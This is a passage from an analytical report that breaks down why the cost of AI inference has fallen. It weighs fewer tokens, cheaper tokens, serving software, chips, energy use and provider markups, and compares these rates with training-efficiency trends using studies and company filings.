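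Still, the two studies together suggest where the savings have come from. In Zhu's data, the cheapest tokens at a fixed level of capability got 1.6× to 2.3× cheaper a year. That is a fall of 0.5 to 0.8 log points, while the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 2.6. If both rates applied to the same models, about a fifth to a third of the fall in the cost of a score would come from cheaper tokens, and the rest from needing fewer of them. The true share is uncertain because the studies cover different periods and use different thresholds. Many models had already reached Zhu's thresholds by January 2025, and prices at such levels fall more slowly.

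### Whether heavier token use cancels out cheaper tokens

In the earlier FrontierMath comparison between o4-mini and GPT-5.2, all of the saving came from using fewer tokens.

| Change over eight months | Factor | Log points |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer tokens | 8.6× cheaper | 2.15 |
| Higher price per token | 2.9× dearer | −1.05 |
| Total cost | 3× cheaper | 1.10 |

At the same pace, the cost would fall by a factor of 5.2 in a full year. This is well below Roodman and Bye's average for mathematics, but it is based on only two OpenAI models, and neither was necessarily the cheapest way to reach that score at the time.

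The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the best models are using more tokens, because much of the recent improvement from reinforcement learning comes from models reasoning for longer, which adds to the cost of every task. If each new capability requires several times more tokens than the last, the best models will get steadily more expensive to use, even if the price per token falls.

Replying to Ord in the Epoch AI essay on the persistence of inference costs, Jean-Stanislas Denain agrees that reinforcement learning makes models more dependent on inference, but thinks Ord underestimates how fast the cost of a given capability falls once a model has reached it. Denain estimates that this cost falls 5× to 10× a year, the same range that Gundlach and colleagues found. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $100 to $200 next year and $10 to $40 the year after.

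The two positions are largely compatible, because Ord discusses the newest capabilities and Denain discusses any fixed capability. If Denain is right, expensive reasoning mostly delays the benefits. A capability that costs ten times what a user can afford would become affordable in 12 to 17 months at Denain's rates, or in about six months at Roodman and Bye's rate for newly reached scores.

But if each generation of models costs more to use than the last, the delay keeps growing. Suppose that the cost of using the newest capabilities rises by a factor g each year, while the cost of any existing capability falls by a factor f. A user with a fixed budget then falls further behind the newest models each year by

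ln g ÷ (ln g + ln f) years.

If costs at the frontier triple each year and existing capabilities get 7× cheaper, the user falls another 0.36 years, or about four months, behind the frontier every year. The models this user can afford still improve, but at 64% of the pace of the best ones. Heavier token use would cancel out the savings entirely only if existing capabilities stopped getting cheaper, and none of the studies of cost per task supports that.

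A company that keeps using AI for the same job, and switches whenever a cheaper model can do it, gets most of the saving that Denain describes. A company that always moves to the newest model pays flagship prices, which have hardly fallen in Du's data, and may also pay for more tokens per task.

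## Measurements with the model or the hardware held fixed

A price trend at a fixed benchmark score reflects both better models and cheaper ways of running them. Tracking the price of a single model separates the two, because its weights stay the same after release and later progress in training cannot make it cheaper to run. Any fall in its price must come from better serving software, cheaper or faster chips, or a smaller markup. In the accounting identity, only the terms for hardware, utilisation and markup can change, as long as users keep asking similar questions.

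### The same model at different dates

The price table behind Epoch AI's trends lists three models at more than one date.

| Model | First price per million tokens | Last price per million tokens | Fall | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $60 (November 2021) | $20 (September 2022) | 3.0× | 4.1× |
| Llama 2 13B | $0.56 (July 2023) | $0.22 (April 2024) | 2.5× | 3.5× |
| Llama 2 7B | $0.20 (December 2023) | $0.13 (April 2024) | 1.5× | 3.2× |

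A fourth name, Command R+, appears twice, but its developer released a new version between the two dates. The first Llama 2 13B price is for the chat version, which has the same number of parameters and so costs the same to run.

The price of Llama 2 13B fell about 3.5× a year, slightly faster than Ho and colleagues' 3× for training, even though the model itself stayed the same and so gained nothing from progress in training. The prices alone don't show what caused the fall. The companies selling the model might have moved it to newer chips, put more requests in each batch, rounded its weights to fewer bits or accepted a smaller margin. The later price may also come from a different company or a slower service. Contract rents for H100s fell about 1.4× a year between late 2023 and late 2024. If the sellers' hardware costs fell at the same rate, that would explain a little over a quarter of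 the price decline, measured on a log scale.

The same table shows how much cheaper serving can contribute to a quality-adjusted price trend. In July 2023, the cheapest model that matched GPT-3's MMLU score was Llama 2 13B at $0.56. By April 2024 it was Llama 2 7B at $0.13, which is 4.3 times cheaper. The larger model's price fell by a factor of 2.5, and switching to the smaller model accounts for the remaining factor of 1.7. Meta had released both models in July 2023, so the drop didn't require any improvement in training after that date.

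These cases probably aren't typical. Zhu's matched-model index fell only 7% a year. A model whose price never changed would probably appear only once in Epoch AI's table, so the repeated entries are likely to overrepresent price cuts. Llama 2 was also a new open-weight model that any company could sell, which put pressure on margins. A provider whose costs fall can also keep its list price unchanged.

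### The same model and chip with new software

Researchers can avoid the problem of margins by measuring how many tokens a chip produces. SemiAnalysis does this with an open-source benchmark called InferenceX. It runs tests continuously across hundreds of chips, using popular open-source serving programs, so anyone can follow one model on one chip as the software improves (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026, *InferenceX v2*). SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* explains that one-off benchmarks quickly become obsolete, and that companies often enter them with software built specially for the test.

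In August 2026 the firm added a test based on coding agents. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, anonymised 393 of their firm's own Claude Code sessions, keeping the pattern of repeated text, and replayed them with varying numbers of simultaneous users. In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. Before 21 August, Nvidia's B200 running a serving program called vLLM delivered about the same performance per dollar on this model as AMD's MI355X. Engineers at Nvidia and the company Inferact then improved vLLM, which put the B200 ahead with no change to the model or the chip. This shows that software alone can change the cost of serving, but it doesn't show how quickly, because the two chips had been about level and even a small improvement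 would have put the B200 ahead. The B200 had already been ahead when running another serving program, SGLang.

The arrangement of a model across chips can also greatly affect output. Quilici and colleagues compared two ways of running MiniMax M3, another open-weight model, on Nvidia's GB200 with 40 simultaneous users. In one arrangement, each of four chips kept its own share of the KV cache. When a later request from the same session went to a different chip, that chip had to process the whole history again. This arrangement produced only 0.60 times as many tokens as the other, so switching to the better one multiplied output by about 1.7.

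Other gains come from reducing idle time. IT-Online describes a feature of Nvidia's software that lets a chip prepare for the next step of a computation before finishing the current one.

Some of the improvement after a model's release comes from fixing early problems. Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, is too large for a single B200 server. Until shortly before the August report, vLLM could not combine speculative decoding with one of the main methods of splitting such a model across servers, so B200s performed very poorly on it. Fixing a problem like this helps only once, so a rate of improvement measured in a model's first months will probably be too high for later years.

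### The same model on different chips

Running the same model on different chips gives a rather different measure of hardware progress from comparing the chips' peak FLOP per dollar. Quilici and colleagues found that Nvidia's B300, using 4-bit numbers, delivered 12 times the H100's performance per dollar on Qwen3.5 397B. Epoch AI rates the GB200, which is from the same Blackwell generation as the B300, at only 1.76 times the H100's peak performance per dollar of purchase price.

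Lower precision explains part of this, since the H100 has no fast 4-bit format. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) compares chips on the same model with precision also held fixed. With 8-bit numbers, Google's TPUv7 delivered up to 50% better performance per dollar than the B200 and B300.

The advantage of newer chips also depends heavily on the model. Nvidia reports that its GB300 system delivers up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of the older H200 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times on Kimi K3. These figures are for the most favourable settings. They also partly reflect how much work engineers have put into the software for each chip. According to Quilici and colleagues, engineers had not focused on tuning the H200's generation of chips for Kimi K3.

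### The Inference Performance Index

According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) introduced Epoch AI's index of memory, communication and arithmetic, which scores chips in GB300 equivalents instead of FLOP per second.

The SemiAnalysis tests show why such an index should include memory. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200 and about the same 8-bit arithmetic speed. Eight B200s have 1,536 gigabytes in total, and eight B300s have 2,304. DeepSeek V4 Pro takes up roughly 800 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, which leaves about 740 gigabytes for the KV cache on the B200s and 1,500 on the B300s, or about twice as much. In the tests, the cache held 22 million tokens on the B200s and 43 million on the B300s. While serving 384 sessions at once, the B300s had 91% of the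 stored text they needed in their own fast memory. The B200s had only 73% with 196 sessions, and had to fetch much of the rest from slower memory.

Differences like this affect estimates for all the world's chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Li combined the index with chip sales data and found that agent capacity grew 4.6× in a year and 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×, a ratio of about 1.8. The difference in log points is 1.53 − 0.96 = 0.57.

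This 1.8× is best understood as a hardware improvement that FLOP counts miss. The estimate combines chip sales with a rating for each type of chip, so it rises when buyers switch to chips with more memory or faster connections. It probably excludes most software improvements on chips already in use. The estimate is for agents, whose long histories need a lot of memory. The gain could be much smaller for short questions with short answers.

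### Energy as a third unit

Inference can also be measured in energy instead of FLOP or dollars. The energy a chip uses to answer a question doesn't depend on markups or shortages, as a price does. It includes the energy used to move data and reflects the savings from using fewer bits per number, which a FLOP count leaves out. Electricity is also scarce enough to limit how many chips companies can run.

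But saving energy has little direct effect on prices. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs less than 6 cents an hour, while renting the GPU costs around $2 an hour.

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) measured the energy use of models small enough to run on a personal computer or workstation. They tested more than 20 models, each with at most 20 billion active parameters, on about a million questions. Nearly half were prompts people sent to ChatGPT, and most of the others were reasoning problems. A chat answer counted as correct if another AI model judged it at least as good as a much larger model's answer. The researchers divided the share of correct answers by the average power in watts.

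For each year, they paired the best small model with a leading chip. The power column below is accuracy divided by their figure for accuracy per watt.

| Year | Model | Hardware | Accuracy | Power | Accuracy per watt, relative to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 293 W | 1 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 271 W | 2.3 |
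| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 171 W | 5.3 |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3× in two years, or 2.3× a year. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to models and a factor of 1.7 to hardware. In effect, they credit models with the entire rise in accuracy (71.3 ÷ 23.2) and hardware with the entire fall in power (293 ÷ 171).

That is different from reaching the same accuracy with 3.1 times less energy, which would correspond to a training estimate or a quality-adjusted price. Accuracy also can't exceed 100%, so from 71.3% it can rise by only another factor of 1.4, even if the energy needed for any particular score continues to fall quickly.

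Energy per question improved more than power, because the newer systems also finished sooner. Accuracy per joule rose 18×, which the paper divides into 3.1× from models and 5.9× from hardware. The paper gives the period as 16 months in one place, but its main comparison covers two years, so the annual rate could be anywhere from 4.2× to 8.7×.

Some of the 5.9× may be due to the models rather than the hardware. The researchers ran one question at a time, so memory bandwidth should largely determine the speed of each answer, and the M4 Max has less bandwidth than the Quadro RTX 6000 (546 gigabytes per second compared with 672). But GPT-OSS-120B uses about 5 billion parameters per token, compared with Mixtral's 13 billion, so the chip has much less to read for each token. That would make answers faster even on the same hardware.

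Their tests of identical models on different chips avoid this problem. Nvidia's B200 achieved 1.6 to 2.3 times the accuracy per joule of Apple's M4 Max. These figures count only the AI chip's energy, measured by software whose readings can be off by 10–15%.

### Ceilings on serving gains

Several ways of serving the same model more cheaply have a limit. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so a provider at 30% can gain at most a factor of 3.3. Larger batches help only until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that, on data-centre chips, handling 64 questions together gave 11 to 20 times the accuracy per joule of handling one at a time, but a provider can make that switch only once.

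Responses usually become too slow for customers before a provider reaches full utilisation. Nexithon Technologies reports results that the industry group MLCommons published for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 chips.

| | 5 simultaneous requests | 1,536 simultaneous requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total output tokens per second | 804 | 48,929 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 161 | 32 |
| Time within which 90% of answers began | 0.2 seconds | 9.2 seconds |

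The same kind of system produces 61 times as many tokens in the busier setting. But Quilici and colleagues expect most services for agents to keep that 90% figure between 0.2 and 5 seconds, so the cheapest setting is mainly useful for work that nobody is waiting for.

Reuse of cached text is also limited, because the model has to process any new text. In the MiniMax M3 tests with 32 users, 4% of the input was new, so chips could in theory have reused the other 96%. The poor arrangement reused only 28.8% and had to process 71.2%, about 18 times the minimum.

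The savings from rounding weights are also limited. Going from 16 bits to 4 takes two halvings, and two more would leave each weight with a single bit. Answer quality may deteriorate well before then. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each step down in precision, among those they tested, cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5. A provider can also cut its markup only so far before it loses money.

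Suppose a provider runs a model at 30% utilisation with 8-bit weights and charges twice its costs. If it reached full utilisation, doubled its speed by switching to 4-bit weights and gave up its markup, its price would fall by a factor of about 13. That would take about two years at Llama 2 13B's rate of 3.5× a year, or eight months at Epoch AI's median rate of 50× a year. Any further decline would have to come from cheaper hardware or a different model.

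## Separating technical progress from margins and hardware prices

Tracking one model's price over time excludes progress in training, but there are too few such cases to describe the whole market. *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, instead estimates how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell across many models, then tries to remove the parts of the decline that came from shrinking margins and cheaper chips. The remaining decline is about 3× a year.

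### Pricing a benchmark run

The prices come from Artificial Analysis, whose website shows only current prices. Gundlach and colleagues took older prices from copies of the site that the Internet Archive had saved since April 2024. For each model, they used the lowest input price and the lowest output price that any provider offered. To calculate the cost of a whole benchmark run, they multiplied these prices by the numbers of tokens that Epoch AI recorded when it ran the model on the benchmark.

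The study used three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond; OTIS Mock AIME (AIME for short), a set of practice problems for an American mathematics competition; and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software bugs. Each change in a model's price added a data point, so GPQA Diamond has 138 points from 93 models. The study excluded models with a price of zero, which were treated as promotions. It also ignored price increases, because these usually meant that a cheap provider had stopped offering an old model.

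They then fitted the equation

log(cost of run) = constant + a × logit(score) + b × years,

where logit(score) = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for as much as one from 50% to 68%. The coefficient b gives the yearly change in cost at a fixed score.

The main sample leaves out every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. The remaining models form the price-performance frontier, the ones a careful buyer might have chosen when they came out.

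| Benchmark | Models | Annual factor | 90% interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Frontier | 5.3× | 2.4×–11.5× | 53 |
| GPQA Diamond | Frontier, open-weight only | 4.6× | 2.2×–9.6× | 35 |
| GPQA Diamond | All | 3.8× | 2.1×–6.8× | 135 |
| GPQA Diamond | All open-weight | 1.2× | 0.6×–2.4× | 72 |
| AIME | Frontier | 11.7× | 5.3×–25.9× | 42 |
| AIME | Frontier, open-weight only | 4.7× | 1.9×–11.3× | 30 |
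| AIME | All | 7.0× | 3.7×–13.2× | 109 |
| AIME | All open-weight | 2.7× | 1.4×–5.2× | 55 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Frontier | 4.7× | 0.7×–32× | 13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | All | 1.6× | 0.4×–6.9× | 21 |

The November 2025 version and the March 2026 revision give the same factors. The interval for SWE-bench Verified extends below 1, where a factor means costs rose, so the data for that benchmark are compatible with no progress. The other intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, since the equation treats several prices for one model as independent observations.

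A single rate per benchmark also hides how much the rate varies by score. When Gundlach and colleagues divided the GPQA Diamond results into score bands, the cost of reaching the highest band fell by a factor of 31 per year, compared with only 1.7 for the lowest. This fits Roodman and Bye's finding that recently reached scores get cheaper fastest.

### Predicting scores from costs

The March 2026 revision also fits the equation in reverse, predicting a model's score from its date and cost. On GPQA Diamond, the logit of frontier models' scores rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 a year at a fixed cost, so about half of the improvement was associated with higher spending. On AIME, the figures are 2.6 and 2.2, so most of the improvement occurred without higher spending.

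These coefficients imply faster price declines than the main results do. On GPQA Diamond, ten times more spending raised the logit by 0.57, so a yearly gain of 0.68 was worth 0.68 ÷ 0.57 = 1.19 powers of ten, or about 16× a year. The same calculation for AIME gives roughly 30×. (Both assume that the cost variable is a base-10 logarithm, which the reported fits imply.)

The two equations disagree because scores and prices are both noisy measures. A GPQA Diamond score is a noisy guide to a model's general capability, and this noise makes the main equation underestimate how steeply cost rises with capability. Because scores rose over the period, the equation also underestimates how much prices fell. Noise in prices makes the reversed equation overestimate both. If noise is the main problem, the true rates lie between 5× and 16× for GPQA Diamond and between 12× and 30× for AIME.

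Meanwhile, the cost of running the leading model on a benchmark rose 3× to 18× a year, according to the revision, though only five to seven models per benchmark count as leading. The average cost of a SWE-bench Verified run hardly changed, but for some models it reached thousands of dollars. Existing scores became 5.3× to 11.7× cheaper to achieve each year. At these rates, a user with a fixed budget would fall another four to eight months behind the leading models each year.

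### Removing margins and hardware

To estimate technical progress from prices, Gundlach and colleagues first restricted the frontier to open-weight models. Anyone with suitable chips can sell access to these models, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. If it does, the open-weight rates of 4.6× and 4.7× reflect little or no change in margins.

On AIME, removing closed models reduces the rate from 11.7× to 4.7×. Gundlach and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to growing competition among closed developers. However, the intervals overlap, and closed developers may instead have made faster technical progress. The first reasoning models, which were especially good at competition mathematics, came out during these months.

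The second step divides by the improvement in hardware, and the paper has a small error here. It uses Rahman's estimate that performance per dollar rises 30% a year, which lowers the cost of a fixed amount of computation by 23% (1 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 0.77). Gundlach and colleagues treated the cost as falling 30% and multiplied their annual factors by 0.7, which is the same as dividing by 1.43. Dividing by 1.30 instead raises the results from 3.2× and 3.3× to 3.5× and 3.6×.

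The choice of hardware estimate matters more than the error. The table divides the open-weight rates by several of the earlier figures for chip prices and rents.

| Hardware improvement per year | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2× (H100 contract rents, late 2024 to October 2025) | 3.8× | 3.9× |
| 1.30× (Rahman's estimate) | 3.5× | 3.6× |
| 1.43× (as used in the paper) | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| 1.49× (Epoch AI, chips sold 2023–2025) | 3.1× | 3.1× |
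| 2× (Epoch AI, chips sold since mid-2024) | 2.3× | 2.3× |

The last row probably removes too much, because providers were still using many older chips in 2025. But all of these figures lie well within the statistical uncertainty. With the 1.30× estimate, the 90% interval for GPQA Diamond runs from 1.7× to 7.4×, and including uncertainty about hardware would widen it.

The remainder, which Gundlach and colleagues call algorithmic progress, includes anything that lowers the cost of a benchmark run other than a fall in the price of peak computation. They describe it as a reduction in the number of operations a problem needs, but it also includes larger batches, 8-bit weights and better use of memory, none of which reduces that number.

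They also note that their result resembles the 3.1× gain that Saad-Falcon and colleagues attributed to better models. But that gain took two years, which is only 1.8× a year, and was not measured at fixed accuracy, so the two results do not support each other much.

### Whether open-weight prices follow costs

A constant markup cancels out, so the method gives a wrong result only if the ratio of price to cost changed between April 2024 and autumn 2025.

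Subsidies could explain part of the price decline. The investment research firm PitchBook argues in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) that the cheapest tokens sell for less than they cost to serve, with private lenders covering the difference. If providers sold at 20% above cost in April 2024 and at 20% below it 19 months later, that change would have lowered prices by a factor of 1.5, or 1.3× a year. Removing this effect would reduce the open-weight rate for GPQA Diamond from 4.6× to about 3.6× a year before the hardware adjustment, and to 2.7× after it.

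Some choices made in preparing the data could also exaggerate the decline. Dropping zero prices removes the most obvious promotions but keeps models offered at, say, a tenth of their cost. A cheap provider may also stop serving an old model because it was losing money on it, in which case the later, higher price would better reflect the cost.

A commenter on an earlier version of the work pointed out that providers consider speed as well as cost when setting prices. Gundlach and colleagues replied that they hoped using the cheapest provider of each model would reduce the problem. This should make the comparison more consistent, but they had no data on whether the cheapest services became slower over the period.

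Growth in the number of users has a similar effect. A provider with more requests can fill larger batches, so its costs fall even if it changes nothing else. This is a real saving, but a small company running the same model for itself would not get it.

Across all 72 data points for open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell just 1.2× a year. After any of the hardware adjustments in the table, that leaves no technical progress or a slight decline. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers design models for many purposes, such as speed or programming, so a model that looks expensive for its GPQA score may be good value for something else.

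That is plausible, and the 1.2× alone does not show that prices and costs diverged. But it means the 3× estimate describes the best available choice rather than the typical model. The best choice also tends to improve as more models and providers enter the market, because the lowest of a hundred prices is usually below the lowest of ten.

### Smaller models and cheaper parameters

The same team, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, had tried to remove hardware progress differently in a 2025 LessWrong post. They compared models released at different times using prices from a single period, mostly May 2025. By then providers were running both old and new models on current chips, so the team did not need to divide by a hardware trend. They measured quality with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and used prices per token rather than the cost of running a benchmark.

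When open-weight models were grouped into three score bands, the lowest available price fell 7× to 28× a year, with a geometric mean of about 12×. A regression that included all open-weight models with scores between 40% and 70% gave a decline of only 3× to 4× a year. Input prices fell almost twice as fast as output prices, so the price of a task with long answers fell more slowly than the average.

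Using prices from one date removes the effect of hardware changes and also much of the gain from better serving software, because improvements to a serving program make most models that run on it cheaper, including the old ones. The comparison mainly captures what developers built into the models themselves. However, few people still used the older models in 2025, so providers had less reason to tune their software for them and could not fill large batches. This would make the older models look more expensive than they needed to be and the trend look steeper.

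The post also divides the price of a token into two parts,

price per token = active parameters × price per parameter.

Distillation, overtraining and mixture-of-experts designs reduce the number of active parameters needed to reach a given score. A more compact KV cache and speculative decoding reduce the price per parameter. The drop in active parameters is more comparable to gains in pretraining efficiency, because the number of active parameters is roughly proportional to FLOP per token.

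Gundlach and colleagues found that the number of active parameters needed for a given score fell at very different rates for strong and weak models. The price per parameter had fallen relatively little among strong models, and the researchers concluded that conventional methods could reduce it further.

This split is only approximate. The post describes the price per parameter as the price of a million tokens divided by *total* parameters, while the first part of the split uses *active* parameters. The two counts are the same for a dense model, but DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many total parameters as active ones, so dividing by the total gives a price per parameter 18 times lower than dividing by the active count. If the calculation followed that description, a switch to mixture-of-experts models would count as progress in both parts.

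### Why Du gives hardware almost no role

By contrast, Du, whose price series by market tier showed much slower declines, concludes that software and better model designs, rather than hardware, drove the fall in costs. Du's decomposition attributes −0.9% of the fall to GPU hardware and 103.7% to a residual. These add up to 102.8%, so labour, energy or some other input must account for about −2.8%.

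The paper gives no equation or table for this calculation, and published hardware trends are hard to reconcile with its result. Du's main example is a 600-fold fall in the price of input tokens, from $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020 to 10 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. The price fell 3.9× a year, or 1.37 log points. If hardware price-performance improved 1.39× a year over the same period, it contributed 0.33 log points, or 24% of the fall. A negative contribution would make sense if Du measured the price of a chip rather than of computation, since each new generation of data-centre chips has tended to cost more.

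Du's shares may also depend on how the calculation divides up a change this large. At 1.39× a year, hardware would have become 4.7 times more cost-effective over the period. If that improvement came first, it lowered the price from $60 to $12.90, which is 79% of the total fall in dollars. If it came last, after the other improvements had cut the price to 47 cents, it lowered the price by only 37 cents, or 0.6% of the total fall. Shares calculated with logarithms are the same whatever the order of the causes.

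The residual also contains more than technology. Du did not separate out margins, so any reduction in markup counts as part of it, and Du's own evidence suggests that margins changed. A statistical test put the clearest break in the price trend at May 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 came out at 14 cents per million input tokens, and Du interprets this as the start of a price war. (Du tried every possible date and kept the one with the strongest result, which makes the reported p-value of 0.005 too low.)

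Du estimates that the market also became less concentrated. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares, fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. A monopoly would score 10,000. Du had no sales data, so the market shares are also estimates.

Gundlach and colleagues' price data begin in April 2024, one month before this break. If Du is right about the price war, the all-licence results include much of its effect, which is a good reason to prefer the open-weight results.

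### What company accounts show about markups

Until recently, outsiders had to infer markups from prices. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before a planned public share sale, partly changed that.

Anthropic's gross margin on inference is 85% by SemiAnalysis's definitions, according to 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, a Chinese news report on the analysts' reading of Anthropic's prospectus. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* uses the same figure. At a margin of m, customers pay 1 ÷ (1 − m) times the cost of serving them, which is about 6.7 times at 85%.

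Broader measures give much lower markups. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, calculates that Anthropic earned about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure in early 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. That spending includes training new models. Sacra's *Anthropic*, which also covers an amended filing from November, puts the third-quarter figure at $1.72. Before the filing, PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter.

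| Measure | Period | Price ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inference gross margin of 85% (SemiAnalysis, reported by 许) | 2026 | 6.7 |
| Estimated gross margin of 44% (PitchBook) | Second quarter of 2026 | 1.8 |
| Revenue ÷ all computing and infrastructure (Lorica) | Early 2025 | 0.4 |
| Revenue ÷ all computing and infrastructure (Lorica, Sacra) | Second quarter of 2026 | 2.08 |
| Revenue ÷ all computing and infrastructure (Sacra) | Third quarter of 2026 | 1.72 |

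The first figure is the closest to the markup in the accounting identity, and it can be consistent with the broader ratios. In the second quarter, computing and infrastructure took 48% of revenue. If serving customers took 15% of revenue, it made up a little under a third of that spending, and training and research could account for most of the rest. Much depends on what SemiAnalysis counts as inference, such as whether it includes the cost of serving free Claude users.

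The broader ratio can also move for reasons unrelated to efficiency. Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed its lower third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing capacity. Price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, only about 3% of third-quarter revenue. Without them, the ratio would have been about 1.78, still well below 2.08.

Much less information is available about OpenAI. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, cites leaked accounts for 2025 that show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. These costs cover the whole company, including research, so the loss does not show whether OpenAI sells its tokens for more than it costs to serve them.

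Price trends depend more on changes in the markup than on its level, and Anthropic's markup seems to have risen. According to 许, SemiAnalysis found that the company's inference revenue per megawatt of computing capacity grew from about $16 million last year to over $60 million. If a megawatt cost the same to run in both years, an 85% margin now implies a margin of about 44% last year, and the markup rose from 1.8× to 6.7×. Some of the extra revenue may come from filling idle capacity or from customers choosing more expensive models. But to the extent that Anthropic kept savings in serving costs as profit, its prices understate how much cheaper its models became to run.

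This makes it harder to attribute the gap on AIME to competition alone. Over the 19 months of data, the difference between 11.7× and 4.7× a year compounds to a factor of about 4.2. For shrinking margins to explain all of it, the markup on closed models would have had to fall by that factor, for example from 6.7× to about 1.6×. Other developers may have cut their margins that much, but the figures for Anthropic, which overlap with the later part of the study, suggest that its margins rose.

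## Both rates in the same unit

Training rates are measured in FLOP and price rates in dollars, so converting between them requires the rate at which hardware price-performance improves. A middle value from the estimates above is 1.37× a year. Multiplying a training rate by 1.37 converts it to dollars, and dividing a price rate by 1.37 removes the contribution of cheaper chips.

### Converting in both directions

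If the computation needed to train a model of fixed quality falls 3× in a year, the cost of training it falls 3 × 1.37 = 4.1×. Gundlach and colleagues found that reaching a given GPQA Diamond score with open-weight models got 4.6× cheaper each year. Converting in the other direction, 4.6 ÷ 1.37 leaves 3.4×. The table converts these and other estimates, including the 6× a year from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and Ho's best guess of 10× in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

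| Annual factor | At constant hardware prices | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Training, fixed loss | 3× | 4.1× |
| Training, combined benchmark score | 6× | 8.2× |
| Training, best guess including post-training | 10× | 13.7× |
| Inference, GPQA Diamond, open-weight frontier | 3.4× | 4.6× |
| Inference, GPQA Diamond, whole frontier | 3.9× | 5.3× |
| Inference, AIME, open-weight frontier | 3.4× | 4.7× |
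| Inference, AIME, whole frontier | 8.5× | 11.7× |
| Inference, median token price trend | 36× | 50× |

At the lowest training rate, training gets cheaper almost as fast as open-weight inference. The highest training rate is faster than every inference rate except the median of Epoch AI's token price trends.

For inference, the middle column is not a pure FLOP count. It still includes changes in utilisation, numerical precision and markup.

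Either unit works for the comparison, as long as both rates use the same one. The open-weight GPQA Diamond rate is about 1.1 times the lowest training rate in both units (4.6 ÷ 4.1 or 3.4 ÷ 3). But this assumes that new chips help training and inference equally. Epoch AI's estimates of agent capacity suggest that inference hardware gained almost another 1.8× a year, for a total of about 2.4× a year. That would lower the open-weight rate from 3.4× to 1.9×, well below the training estimates. This correction is probably too large here, because the capacity figures cover a later period and agents need much more memory than short benchmark questions do.

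The choice of hardware trend also affects the results. API prices are not adjusted for inflation, while Epoch AI's hardware rate of 1.49× a year is in constant 2025 dollars and would be 1.45× without the adjustment. The year the chips were sold makes a bigger difference. Chips sold in 2024 averaged 23% more performance per dollar than those sold in 2023, and chips sold in 2025 averaged 91% more than those sold in 2024. The right conversion for an API price therefore depends on how old the provider's chips were.

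### Splitting the gap

We can use logarithms to measure how much of the gap between the training and inference rates each correction explains. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of a given score fell 5.3× a year across the whole price-performance frontier. With a training rate of 3× a year, the gap is ln(5.3 ÷ 3), or 0.57 log points a year. The table splits this gap into hardware, markup and a remainder. The estimate of markup is the difference in rate between the whole frontier and its open-weight part.

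| Part of the gap | GPQA Diamond | Share | AIME | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | ln 1.37 = 0.315 | 55% | ln 1.37 = 0.315 | 23% |
| Markup | ln(5.315 ÷ 4.602) = 0.144 | 25% | ln(11.664 ÷ 4.680) = 0.913 | 67% |
| Remainder | ln(4.602 ÷ 1.37 ÷ 3) = 0.113 | 20% | ln(4.680 ÷ 1.37 ÷ 3) = 0.130 | 10% |
| Whole gap | ln(5.315 ÷ 3) = 0.572 | 100% | ln(11.664 ÷ 3) = 1.358 | 100% |

The markup shares are probably too high, especially the 67% for AIME, because they are calculated as if shrinking margins caused the whole difference between open-weight and other models.

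The percentages are also far less precise than they look. The 90% interval for the GPQA Diamond rate runs from 2.4× to 11.5×, so even if the 3× for training were exact, the gap could be anywhere from −0.20 to 1.35 log points, and shares of a gap that may be zero don't mean much. The range for the AIME gap, 0.56 to 2.16 log points, excludes zero, but its remainder could be anywhere from −0.75 to 1.01. The shares also depend heavily on the hardware rate. For GPQA Diamond, hardware accounts for 46% of the gap at a rate of 1.30×, with a remainder of 29%, and for 70% at 1.49×, with a remainder of 5%.

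The training baseline matters even more. The next table compares trends in inference prices and training costs, both in dollars. A negative number means training got cheaper faster than inference did.

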